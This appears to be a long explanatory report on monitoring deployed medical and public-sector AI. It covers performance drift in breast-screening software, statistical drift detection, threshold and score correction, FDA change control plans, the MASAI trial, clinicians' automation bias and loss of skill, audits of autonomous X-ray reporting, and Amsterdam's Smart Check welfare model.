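The researchers also compared the program with the first reader across groups defined by age, ethnicity, deprivation and breast density, and found no consistent disadvantage. They could not rule out a loss of sensitivity beyond the five-point margin for women in the most deprived tenth of areas or for women of mixed ethnicity. The second group had only 21 cancers, so its result is weak evidence either way. Kelly and colleagues estimate that a reliable comparison needs 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers in each group.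 They also excluded women without a follow-up screen, which may have removed some of those whom screening serves worst.

Equipment made a clearer difference. The program recalled 6.3% of the 77,840 women imaged on Hologic's older machine, the Lorad Selenia, and 10.9% of the 4,692 imaged on the newer Selenia Dimensions. The paper describes this as a doubling, though the figures give a factor of 1.7. The evidence is weaker than in Scotland because the two machines imaged different women. But two programs from different developers both recalled too many women on the Selenia Dimensions, so a fault specific to one program is a less likely explanation.

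In the prospective second stage, from November 2023 to February 2024, the program scored 9,266 new mammograms at 12 sites in London without influencing any decision. The team had set the program's thresholds using data from about 2016. After two weeks, they checked the recall rates and raised the thresholds.

| | Program, first weeks | First reader, first weeks | Program, after reset | First reader, after reset |
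|---|---|---|---|---|
| Service 1 | 11.3% | 3.8% | 6.7% | 4.7% |
| Service 2 | 12.3% | 5.3% | 10.0% | 4.7% |

The team wanted the program to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first reader. After the reset, service 1 barely met that target and service 2 missed it by more than three points. The AUC, calculated per breast, was 0.98 in both the old and the new data, so the program ranked cases as well as before.

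Kelly and colleagues blame the eight-year gap between the two sets of data. In that time, the services introduced new machines and the human readers became more specific. The share of women with cancer also varied during the trial. The team could not separate the effects of these changes. The readers' higher specificity lowers the figure that the team used as a target, but it cannot raise the program's own recall rate.

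### Methods for detecting drift

The simplest check compares recent data with a reference set from a period when the model worked well. Engineers can compare the inputs, such as image brightness or a laboratory value, or the model's scores. One common measure, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions:

D = max over s of |F_ref(s) − F_new(s)|

Here F(s) is the share of cases that score s or less. In the example of ten women, 70% scored 0.25 or less before the upgrade and 30% did afterwards. No other score gives a larger gap, so D is 0.4. A gap of that size could easily arise by chance with ten women, but with 100,000 even a trivial gap would be statistically significant, so engineers cannot use the test to judge whether a change matters.

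A control chart follows one number over time. The CUSUM chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small excesses that would each look like noise:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − μ − k)

In this formula x_t is the latest value, μ is the expected value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The sum starts at zero, and the chart raises an alarm when S_t exceeds a limit h.

Suppose a service expects a recall rate of 10% and sets k at 2 percentage points and h at 10. A month at 11% adds nothing. A jump to 30%, like those in Scotland, adds 18 points and triggers the alarm at once. A steady 14% adds only 2 points a month, so the alarm comes in the sixth month. A smaller k or h would catch this drift sooner but cause more false alarms. The chart also works best with one line for each machine, since averaging over five machines would make a jump on one of them harder to see.

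Small numbers make any such chart unreliable. If a machine images 250 women a week and its true recall rate is 10%, the weekly rate can range from about 6% to 14% by chance alone. *A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) describes a CUSUM chart at a hospital in Bern that tracked the difference in AUC between male and female patients for a model that predicts circulatory failure. The chart briefly crossed its limit of 0.225, reaching 0.231, and then fell back. The paper attributes the spike to the small number of patients in each 18-day period.

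Neither method measures accuracy, which requires labels, the true answers for recent cases. Where labels are scarce, engineers can combine a few of them with many predictions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, use a second model to guess the missing labels and then correct for its mistakes. In its basic form, the estimate is:

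R = (average loss on N unlabelled cases, using guessed labels) + (average over n labelled cases of: loss using the true label − loss using the guessed label)

If the loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, R is an error rate. Suppose the deployed model's error is 8% when measured against the guessed labels on 1,000 unlabelled cases. On 50 labelled cases, its error is 10% against the guessed labels and 14% against the true ones. The guessed labels understate the error by four percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 12%. The correction makes the estimate right on average even if the second model is poor, though a poor second model makes the estimate less precise.

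The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong evidence that the average error since deployment exceeds the original error by more than a set tolerance. The condition is L_t > U_0 + ε, where L_t is a lower confidence bound on the average error since deployment, U_0 is an upper bound on the original error and ε is the tolerance. The bounds limit the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitor runs.

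In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gradually added noise to the pictures that an image classifier received. At each step the monitor got one labelled picture and 15 unlabelled ones. The true error passed the limit at step 600. A method that used both kinds of picture raised an alarm at about step 760, and one that used only the labelled pictures did so at about step 800. A method that used no labels never raised an alarm. Adding the unlabelled pictures therefore cut the delay from about 200 steps to about 160, a useful but modest gain. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole period since deployment, so good early results mask recent errors.

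### Late labels and harmless drift

Breast screening is a hard case for any method that needs labels. A woman whom the readers recall may have a biopsy result within weeks, but the label for a woman they do not recall comes only when a cancer appears or her next mammogram is clear, up to three years later. The early labels therefore come mostly from women with suspicious images, but Zhang and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the labelled cases are a random sample of current ones. After two weeks in London, the team had no outcomes, so it used the recall rate instead.

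Cancer is also rare, and the London trial found 73 cases in about two months. If the software caught 90% of them, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points, so a fall to 85% could pass unnoticed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) points out that scarce labels also make it hard to detect when a model gets worse for one group of patients.

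Hospitals therefore tend to monitor a model's inputs, even though changes in them are only weakly linked to its performance. According to Leest and colleagues, losing a whole group of columns may hardly affect a model, while a short delay in updating one other column may affect it badly. The cause of a change in the inputs also matters. They tested a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, and estimated its current performance by reweighting old labelled cases to resemble the new data. When customers really had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1. When a simulated database fault recorded active customers as inactive, it was off by 0.16.

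A real case of drift at Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, did little harm. Noori and colleagues describe a Clalit model that uses 48 items from a patient's record to predict admission to hospital within a year. Nurses follow up high-risk patients more often. In mid-2023 Clalit's monitoring system detected a shift in one item, the latest blood level of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase. The laboratories had switched to a new test kit in March, and the recorded values changed gradually as patients came in for new tests.

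Clalit then ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months of drift, the predicted risk had moved by more than 0.1 percentage points for nearly 10% of patients, and by more than one percentage point for about 1%. For most patients, the change was too small to matter. Clalit was fortunate that the enzyme had little weight in the model, because the same shift in a more important input could have changed which patients got a nurse's attention. The analysis compared the predictions with each other but not with actual admissions.

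A drift alarm still has some use when the model's performance hasn't dropped. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes that developers can learn something from such drift about where else the model will work. But staff have to investigate each alarm to find out whether performance has dropped.

The opposite can happen too. Noori and colleagues followed a model that predicts which patients will miss an appointment at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. During severe weather, patients missed more appointments and the model's AUC fell by up to 0.084 from a baseline of 0.646. A monitor that checked only booking data could have detected little unusual about the appointments.

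### Thresholds, score correction and retraining

Changing the threshold is the easiest fix, and it suits cases where the software still ranks images well. Each site, machine or software version can have its own threshold. Choosing one properly requires local images with known outcomes, and the Aberdeen researchers doubted that many screening centres had enough data or expertise. The London team avoided this problem by choosing a threshold to meet a target recall rate. This works within weeks, but the recall rate doesn't show how many cancers the new threshold misses.

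A Swiss study shows that one threshold may not suit every type of X-ray machine. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial program on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. The program scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and the median score was 10 on Siemens machines, 8 on GE and 3 on Philips. With one threshold for all three, the program flagged 18.6% of mammograms overall but only 5.0% of those from Philips machines, and it caught 23 of the 35 cancers in the Philips mammograms.

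Separate thresholds reduced the share flagged from 18.6% to 12.7% and raised the number of cancers caught on Philips machines to 27, compared with the radiologists' 33. Blum and colleagues conclude that a screening programme may have to stop using the software on such a machine. The estimate is rough because it is based on 35 cancers, and probably optimistic because the researchers chose and tested the thresholds on the same data.

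The Philips scores were too low, which is more dangerous than the Scottish error. Staff would soon notice if a program recommended recalling half of all women. Low scores are harder to notice because they produce fewer recalls and a lighter workload, and the missed cancers appear months or years later. A radiologist who reads images from several machines may also be reassured by a low score, even though it means little on that machine.

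Another repair leaves the threshold alone and corrects the scores. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, from Kheiron and Imperial College London, match the scores from a new machine to those from a reference machine:

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

A score higher than 93% of scores on the new machine becomes the score higher than 93% of those on the reference machine. In the example of ten women, the third-highest score after the upgrade, 0.44, becomes 0.33, the third-highest score before it. The fourth-highest, 0.36, becomes 0.25, so the old threshold of 0.30 again flags three women.

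The correction needs no labels, and data from 250 women screened on the new machine were enough for good results. On one machine that was not in a research model's training data, the sum of sensitivity and specificity rose from 1.30 to 1.65. On two other machines the sum barely changed, but the correction restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. The researchers also simulated a software upgrade by sharpening the images, and the correction adapted quickly.

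The correction has two main limits. Like the calibration fix for the ovarian-tumour model, it cannot improve the ranking. It also assumes that cancer is equally common in both groups of women. If a new site had twice as many cancers, the model would rightly give more high scores, and the correction would lower them until the share of women flagged was the same as before. Roschewitz and colleagues therefore suggest waiting a few days between detecting a shift and correcting it, so a person can look for other causes.

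Retraining is the remaining option when the ranking itself has become less accurate. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to deal with moderate drift, but think large changes in how machines produce images may require retraining. Developers then need new images with known outcomes, which again means a long wait for labels, and they have to validate what is in effect a new model.

### Change control plans in the United States

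Medical regulators approve a particular version of a product, so a repair can itself need approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer describe future changes in its original application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application for each one.

*FDA Finalizes PCCP Guidance for AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2024), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes the three parts of a predetermined change control plan (PCCP): a list of the planned modifications, an account of how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and an assessment of their effects. For example, a maker of screening software might plan to reset the threshold for new X-ray machines within a stated range, after a test on a stated number of local mammograms. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical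 Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that changes outside the plan can still require a new application.

The FDA first proposed predetermined change control plans in a 2019 paper, and Congress later wrote them into law. The agency published guidance for AI products on 4 December 2024. It issued the final version on 18 August 2025, according to *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025). The agency's website still listed that version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (FDA, 2025), as final in February 2026.

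Such a plan would make a repair like Scotland's quicker, but someone would first have to notice that a repair was needed. European law requires the makers of high-risk systems to monitor them, but to catch the next upgrade early, a screening service needs to know about it before the X-ray machine is back in use and check the software's scores in the days that follow.

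## Breast-screening software and the radiologist

In the Aberdeen and London tests described above, the software did not affect any woman's care. Once a screening service acts on the software's scores, its main protection against a wrong score is a radiologist who looks at the same images and can disagree. Many countries are short of breast radiologists, so a service has to decide how much it can reduce human reading and whether the remaining reading would catch the software's mistakes.

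The strongest evidence comes from the Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence). Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard reading by two radiologists or to software-supported reading. Neither the women nor the staff who took the X-rays knew who was in which group, but the radiologists did.

### How the score set the number of readers

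MASAI used Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. It gives each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, on a scale meant to put about a tenth of mammograms at each level. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe what followed from the score:

1. If the score was between 1 and 9, one radiologist read the mammogram.
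2. If it was 10, two radiologists read it. The second could see the first one's opinion, as is usual in that region.
3. The top 1% also carried an extra-high-risk label. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The radiologist saw the risk score from the start, in the worklist and next to the images. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious spots and gave each its own score. These marks stayed hidden until the radiologist had read the images. The software never recalled anyone by itself. A radiologist who was unsure could refer the case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decided together.

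The designers showed radiologists the risk score early to make use of its influence on them. They expected radiologists who knew how rare cancer was among low-scoring exams to raise fewer false alarms on those exams, and to miss fewer cancers among high-scoring ones. Other designs limit the software's influence by withholding its opinion until the consensus meeting.

In interim results for the first 80,033 women, most of the cancers in the software group had the top score.

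| Risk score | Women | Readers | Cancers found | Mammograms per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 14 |

The table omits 306 women whose mammograms the software failed to score. If a radiologist reads 50 mammograms an hour, as Lång and colleagues assume, finding one cancer among mammograms scored 1 to 7 takes about 100 hours. Among those scored 10, it takes two radiologists just over half an hour combined.

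The radiologists' contribution is clearest in the extra-high-risk group. The software put 490 women in it, and the radiologists recalled 189, of whom 136 had cancer. If they had recalled all 490, total recalls in the software group would have risen by about a third, from 861 to 1,162. The interim results could not show whether any of the other 301 women had a cancer that the radiologists dismissed.

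### Results for the whole trial

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found at screening for all the women in the trial. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the interval cancers, the trial's main outcome.

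| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the software group, because about 92% of the women had one reader instead of two. The study did not measure the hours saved. Screening in that group found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms.

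For interval cancers, MASAI was a non-inferiority trial. It tested whether the rate with the software was worse than the rate without it by more than 20%, a margin the investigators chose. The rate with the software was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The upper end of the interval is just below 1.20, so the software passed. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, and the observed 12% reduction could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) presented that reduction as an achievement of the software, which the trial did not establish.

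The gain in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The interval-cancer rates correspond to about 82 cases with the software and 93 without, so screening with the software found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Two large random groups should have had nearly the same number of cancers, yet the totals are 420 with the software and 355 without. Chance may explain some of the 65 extra cases. The others are cancers that would have been found later, for example at the next screening, or that would never have caused harm. Finding cancers that would never have caused harm is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to treatment that doesn't benefit the woman. All 65 cases count as successes in the software group's sensitivity, which would be 77% without them.

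The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 additional cancers, 53 were invasive, and most of the increase was in small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The two groups had the same number of low-grade in situ cancers, the kind most likely to be harmless. However, 33 of the 53 additional invasive cancers were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The software group had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than two centimetres (38 against 48), but Gommers and colleagues present these comparisons as descriptive only.

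### Limits of the trial

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, Sánchez (2026) points out that none of the three MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science (*'A second set of eyes'*) that the interval-cancer rate is a very good stand-in for mortality. Even if she is right, the trial showed only that this rate was not much worse with the software than without it.

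All the readings took place at one centre, on images from one model of X-ray machine. The centre recalled about 2% of women, less than half the usual UK rate. Of its 16 radiologists, 14 had more than five years' experience, and only those with more than two years could read alone. A service with less experienced staff, or one that changed its X-ray equipment, might get different results.

The software has changed too. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of what appears to be the same program on Norwegian mammograms. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for the version used in MASAI. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

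Results from other countries make it less likely that the Swedish gain was peculiar to one centre. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that detection in Denmark's programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with software, while the reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with software and 5.7 without, at almost the same recall rate. Neither comparison was a randomised trial, so differences between the women or the periods may account for part of the gain.

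MASAI also changed several things at once. The software group had fewer readers, and those readers saw risk scores and marks on the images. No group had a single radiologist working without software. The trial therefore supports the arrangement as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the remaining radiologist contributed or how well that person would have caught a serious failure of the software.

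### Radiologists and wrong advice

Experiments can test this directly by giving radiologists wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms, so that the radiologists would come to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

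| Readers' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced readers rated most of the mammograms incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to a clinic, because the system was fake, its 30% error rate was far higher than that of real products, and no patient depended on the answers. The study also compared readers' accuracy with right and wrong suggestions, so some of the gap may be because the right ones helped. A reader can also choose the wrong category without changing the decision about whether to recall the patient.

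A later experiment examined missed cancers, which are closer to the danger in a triage system. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues tracked the eye movements of ten NHS readers, who had a median of 14 years' experience, as they interpreted 60 examinations with and without the software's prompts. The readers' median sensitivity for cancers that the software had missed was 71% without the software and 39% with it, according to Sánchez. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that they spent 34 seconds on images with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on images with none. Ten readers is a small sample, and the researchers deliberately included more errors than a clinic would see.

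In an editorial described by Diagnostic Imaging (2026), the radiologist Paola Clauser noted that experienced readers judged false alarms well but tended to go along with the software when it missed a cancer. A false alarm gives the reader something to inspect and reject, but when the software marks nothing, the reader has to search the whole image without a prompt from the software.

MASAI does not contradict these experiments. Lång and colleagues inferred that the software had caused no harmful automation bias, because false alarms had not increased. But that tests only whether radiologists accept false alarms. If a low score made radiologists less careful, they would miss cancers. The best evidence against a serious problem of that kind is the later finding on interval cancers. That finding is a net result, so cancers caught thanks to the software could offset others that radiologists missed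 because of it. It also applies only while the software works as well as it did in the trial. Clauser warns that radiologists used to a good system may overlook a change in its performance after an update to the software or the X-ray machine.

Radiologists may also trust the software more as they use it. MASAI's advantage in cancer detection rose from 20% in the interim analysis to 29% in the full trial, and Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists had learned to work with the software and perhaps trusted it more. Greater trust is useful while the software works well, but it would make a later failure harder to catch.

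Training and explanations only partly protect doctors from misleading AI output. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of teaching about AI, worked through six written cases with a language model. Those who received advice with serious errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received sound advice. Every doctor had taken the course, so the trial cannot show how much the course helped. Heatmaps, another remedy, colour the parts of an image that most affected the software's output. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports that they reduced biased decisions among junior readers from 41.7% to 20.0% of manipulated cases. Among senior readers, about one case in six still led to a biased decision.

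People also defer to other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they believed it came from a machine or a human expert. Ordinary double reading may have the same weakness when the second radiologist can see the first one's opinion, as in MASAI's control group.

Radiologists can also make the opposite mistake and overrule software that is right. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, software read first and a radiologist second. The radiologists missed 45 cancers in 1,760 readings, including 13 that the software had correctly flagged. So a human check can remove some of the software's benefit as well as some of its errors.

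### Loss of skill

A radiologist who relies on software for years may also become worse at reading scans without it. The main evidence for this risk comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look in the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The standard measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma.

Software that highlights possible adenomas on the screen raises this share. Sánchez cites two randomised trials in which the share rose from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients and from 20.3% to 29.1% among 1,058. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how doctors at four Polish centres performed without such software after they had started using it. They compared unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after.

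The 19 doctors, all experienced, found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 after (22.4%). The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), which means that about one patient in 17 would leave with an adenoma that the doctor would previously have found. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for other measured differences.

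The study was not randomised and compared two short periods, so the patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. Doctors may also have sent different patients to unaided examination once they had a choice. Sánchez therefore treats the result as an early signal, and no one yet knows whether the loss lasts or occurs in other specialties. The loss would matter most when the software fails or is unavailable.

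MASAI's design may have protected its radiologists from losing skill at reading without software. Before each session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms to read, so they worked without software in about half of their sessions. If using the software in the other half had weakened their unaided reading, they would have detected fewer cancers in the control group, and the software would have looked better than it was. There is no sign that this happened, since the control group's detection rate was 5.0 per 1,000, the same as in the programme before the trial. Radiologists in a service that used the software for every mammogram would not get this regular practice at unaided reading.

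### Where to place the human reader

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) compared 17 ways of combining software and radiologists, using the mammograms of 10,889 women in Aberdeen. The software was a newer version of Mia, the program from the earlier Scottish test. Two radiologists read every mammogram as usual. If they did not recall a woman but the software would have, radiologists looked at her images again. The researchers simulated most of the other arrangements from the recorded opinions. The table shows three results alongside MASAI's and adds a rough calculation for a service in which nobody reads mammograms with scores of 1 to 7.

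| Arrangement | Who reads | Evidence | Compared with two radiologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software as an extra reader | Two radiologists, plus a review of cases that only the software flags | Live use | 11 more cancers, 6% more reading |
| Software as second reader when it agrees with the first | One radiologist, plus a second when they disagree | Simulation | One cancer missed, 44% less reading |
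| Software as second reader only when both would not recall | One radiologist, plus a second for all other cases | Simulation | No cancers missed, 37% less reading |
| Triage | One radiologist for scores of 1–9, two for 10 | Randomised trial (MASAI) | 29% more cancers, 44% less reading |
| Radiologists read only scores of 8–10 | Nobody for scores of 1–7 | Calculation from MASAI's interim counts | About 80% less reading |

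In the extra review, radiologists looked again at 1,345 women whom the software had flagged but they had not recalled. They spent half a minute or less on most of them and recalled 55, of whom 11 had cancer. The main arrangement, which de Vries and colleagues had chosen in advance, combined this review with using the software as second reader for women whom neither it nor the first radiologist would recall. This arrangement raised cancer detection by 10.4% with practically the same number of recalls. It reduced reading by 31% if one radiologist decided each disputed case and by 19% if three did.

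These simulations assume that radiologists would read the same way if their workload and role changed. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* gives a reason to doubt this, because triage changes the proportion of cancers in a radiologist's list, and the radiologist may unconsciously change their threshold for recalling someone in response. Aberdeen also paused changes to its X-ray machines during the study because of the earlier trouble with them. The software could not read about a tenth of the mammograms, which fell outside its intended use.

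A second reader also creates disagreements that someone must settle. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* used records from 50,000 women at two NHS centres, and 22 readers judged the 8,732 disputed cases. Software plus one radiologist was no worse than two radiologists, within a five-point margin. The 22 readers dismissed many of the software's false alarms, but they also dismissed some flags on women whose cancer appeared later. In Kelly and colleagues' London-led evaluation of Google's program, the same arrangement cut reading time by 32% and raised detection by 17.7% in a simulation.

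The largest reduction in reading comes from leaving unread the mammograms that the software scores as low-risk. In MASAI's interim data, leaving out those scored 1 to 7 would have removed about two-thirds of the remaining readings and left unread at least six of the 244 cancers found. That loss is comparatively small, since the software group found 41 more cancers than the control group. But radiologists also recall women who report a lump, regardless of the image. About a quarter of the recalls among scores of 1 to 9 were for symptoms, so a service that stopped reading low-scoring images would need another way to deal with women who report symptoms.

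There is less evidence for removing people altogether. A Swedish study by Dembrower and colleagues found that software alone did about as well as two radiologists, according to AuntMinnie. But two radiologists reviewed each case the software flagged and decided whether to recall the woman. The study is therefore better evidence for letting software do the initial reading alone than for letting it decide whom to recall.

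### Audits of software that reads alone

The UK debate about chest X-rays shows what else a service loses when nobody reads the images. Chest X-rays make up about 40% of diagnostic imaging. The country has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs, and about 330,000 X-rays have waited more than 30 days for a report. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether software could report the normal ones by itself and leave the rest to radiologists.

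UK radiation rules currently forbid software from reporting normal X-rays on its own, because a human operator must sign off each report. One Oxipit product already has European approval for the task. To be safe, such software needs a threshold at which it misses very few abnormal X-rays. Studies with sensitivities above 99% had specificities of only 28% to 67%, so radiologists would still have to read between a third and nearly three-quarters of the normal images. A normal image also does not always mean the patient is well. A lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan even if the X-ray is clear.

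Hospitals normally find reporting errors through discrepancy audits, in which radiologists compare reports and investigate disagreements. When a radiologist reads every image, each disagreement with the software also tests it without extra work. If the software alone reports an image as normal, there is no second opinion to compare, and an error may stay hidden until the patient becomes ill. Nash and colleagues think reports of harm would not make up for this missing comparison, since staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

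They propose that radiologists report a random selection of the X-rays that the software has called normal. The selection has to be random for the result to represent all the unread images. Doctors' requests for a second look would help individual patients, but most would concern patients whose symptoms did not fit the report.

The main difficulty is the size of the sample. Suppose that the software clears 100,000 X-rays a year and is wrong about one in 1,000 of them. If radiologists re-read a random 1%, they can expect to find one error, and there is a 37% chance that they will find none. When an audit of n images finds no errors, a useful approximation gives the highest error rate still plausible at 95% confidence:

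highest plausible error rate ≈ 3 / n

The hospital would therefore need about 3,000 audited X-rays without a single error to show that the true rate is below one in 1,000.

Breast screening would be harder still to audit. If nobody routinely read MASAI's 30,464 low-risk mammograms, a 5% audit would cover about 1,500 of them and include, on average, 0.3 of the six cancers that radiologists found in the whole group. It could detect only a severe failure. If the software gave low scores to half of the 244 cancers, the audit would include about six of that half. A service would also need the faster checks on scores and recall rates, which don't require diagnoses.

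A radiologist who knows that the software has cleared an image may look at it less carefully, which is the bias the audit is supposed to guard against. The audit images should therefore go into the ordinary worklist without a label. Nash and colleagues also warn that radiologists who see only abnormal or difficult images may lose their sense of what normal looks like, and that trainees need normal images to learn from. The randomly chosen audit images could give both groups some practice with normal images, though reading them would take up some of the time that the software was meant to save.

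Someone also has to be able to act when an audit finds problems. Nash and colleagues report that no established framework exists for deciding who is accountable when autonomous software makes an error. Some people would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital that chose to use the software.

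## A welfare-fraud model tested in Amsterdam

Whether a welfare application deserves an investigation depends on the judgement of the officials who handle it, so no test can settle the question the way a biopsy can settle whether a woman has breast cancer. In 2019 the city of Amsterdam began designing a model called Smart Check (Slimme Check in Dutch) that would learn this judgement from past cases and apply it to new applications. The city tested the model for bias, corrected it, and ran it on live applications in 2023. That November the city ended the pilot because it could not rule out discrimination.

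Outsiders know an unusual amount about Smart Check because the city gave its code and documents to journalists from Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, who worked with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Privacy law barred the city from sharing applicants' records. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, the journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier figures, though the main findings stayed the same.

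### What the city wanted

Dutch authorities had a bad record with such systems. The national government had used an algorithm to look for fraud, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. This childcare benefits scandal came to light in 2019, and the government resigned over it in 2021. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) recounts that a court in The Hague ruled another fraud-detection system, SyRI, unlawful in 2020.

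In Amsterdam, a caseworker reviews each welfare application and can send a suspicious one to investigators. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), reprinted from MIT Technology Review, investigators can request bank records, summon the applicant and in some cases visit the home unannounced, and payments may be late in the meantime. Investigators find nothing wrong in more than half of these cases.

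Smart Check was meant to replace the caseworker's first look. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the aim was more to keep people out of debt than to catch fraudsters, since anyone who is overpaid has to repay the excess.

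### The model and its training data

Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, a model that people can inspect input by input. In its basic form it works like the logistic regression in the first Epic sepsis model, except that a learned curve replaces each fixed weight:

z = w₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₁₅(x₁₅)

The model turns z into a probability in the same way. Each curve f shows how much each value of an input raises or lowers the risk score, so an official can see why an application scored highly. The 15 inputs included the applicant's assets, earlier benefits or applications, and the number of addresses on file. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies, which are inputs that reveal such characteristics indirectly. A postcode, for example, can be a proxy for ethnic background. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to investigators.

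The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, each labeled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". That label covers honest mistakes as well as fraud, and the city admitted that staff interpreted it subjectively. If investigators treated a missing document as a minor mistake by one applicant and a serious one by another, the model would learn their inconsistency as if it were a real difference between the applicants.

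The choice of whom to investigate also affects the records, but less predictably. Suppose Dutch and non-Dutch applicants make errors equally often, but caseworkers investigate Dutch applicants only on strong suspicion and find errors in 30 of 40 cases. They investigate non-Dutch applicants on weaker suspicion and find errors in 40 of 80. Dutch applicants would then look riskier in the records, at 75% against 50%, although caseworkers had treated non-Dutch applicants more harshly. Biased labels could have the opposite effect and make non-Dutch applicants look riskier. Nobody can tell from the investigation files alone which effect is larger, because the files contain no outcomes for people nobody suspected.

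### Four measures of fairness

The city ran the first version of the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-investigated the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model.

| Measure | Calculation | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
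| Share flagged | Flagged / all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | Wrongly flagged / all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | Wrongly flagged / applicants who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
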